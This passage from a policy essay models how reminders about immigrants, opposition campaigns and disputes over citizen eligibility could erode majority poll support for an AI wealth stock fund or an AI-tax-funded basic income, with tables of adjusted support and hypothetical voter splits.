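In the survey experiments on immigration and race, reminding people of an out-group lowered support for redistribution by at most about five percentage points. Subtracting five points from each of the American polls still leaves a majority. A campaign would also reduce support in other ways. California's billionaire tax received about 13 points less support at the ballot box than in an early survey, so the last row of the table subtracts another 13 points.

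| | Stock fund, Sanders not named | Stock fund, Sanders named | Basic income paid by a tax on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the poll | 69% | 64% | 59% |
| After an out-group reminder (−5 points) | 64% | 59% | 54% |
| After losses like those in California (−13 more) | 51% | 46% | 41% |

The reminder alone would have to be nearly four times as strong to defeat the stock fund and almost twice as strong to defeat the basic income. But combined with an ordinary opposition campaign and an unpopular sponsor, its five points could easily decide the result. The last row probably subtracts too much, because some of California's losses may have come from party loyalty, which the effect of Sanders's name also includes. It also treats the decision as a referendum, although Congress would decide on a national fund.

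A real campaign could reduce support for sharing AI wealth more than the experiments did. The experiments' reminders contained no information about the policy, but campaigners could tell voters that unauthorised immigrants will receive a cheque. People who heard "the American public" in Verasight's question may have pictured citizens, so this would be new information to them. Party leaders would repeat the claim for months, and Republicans have already responded strongly to the name of one opponent.

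A real dispute over eligibility could also reduce support less than a survey suggests. Supporters would respond, and most Americans have heard arguments about immigrants and benefits many times. The stakes would be clearer than in a survey, at least if the dividend grew well beyond $1,020. Most importantly, the sponsors could restrict payments to citizens, which would weaken advertisements about payments to non-citizens. A Republican Congress has already accepted a small benefit restricted in this way. The 2025 tax law gives $1,000 in an investment account to children born from 2025 to 2028 who are citizens.

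That escape works only if supporters of a broader dividend accept the narrower one. No poll has measured how the 69% who support the fund divide on this, so the table shows two hypothetical splits.

| Share of all voters | Most supporters are flexible | Supporters are split |
|---|---|---|
| Would support either version | 45% | 25% |
| Would support it only if it excluded non-citizens | 19% | 22% |
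| Would support it only if it included all residents | 5% | 22% |
| Oppose both versions | 31% | 31% |
| **Total for a citizens-only dividend** | **64%** | **47%** |
| **Total for a dividend for all residents** | **50%** | **47%** |

In the first case, legislators can drop non-citizens and keep a comfortable majority. In the second, neither version can pass, even though 69% want to share AI wealth and nobody has changed their mind about taxing AI companies. Opponents could defeat the fund by forcing a vote on who is eligible, which would divide its supporters without persuading any of them that the fund was a bad idea.
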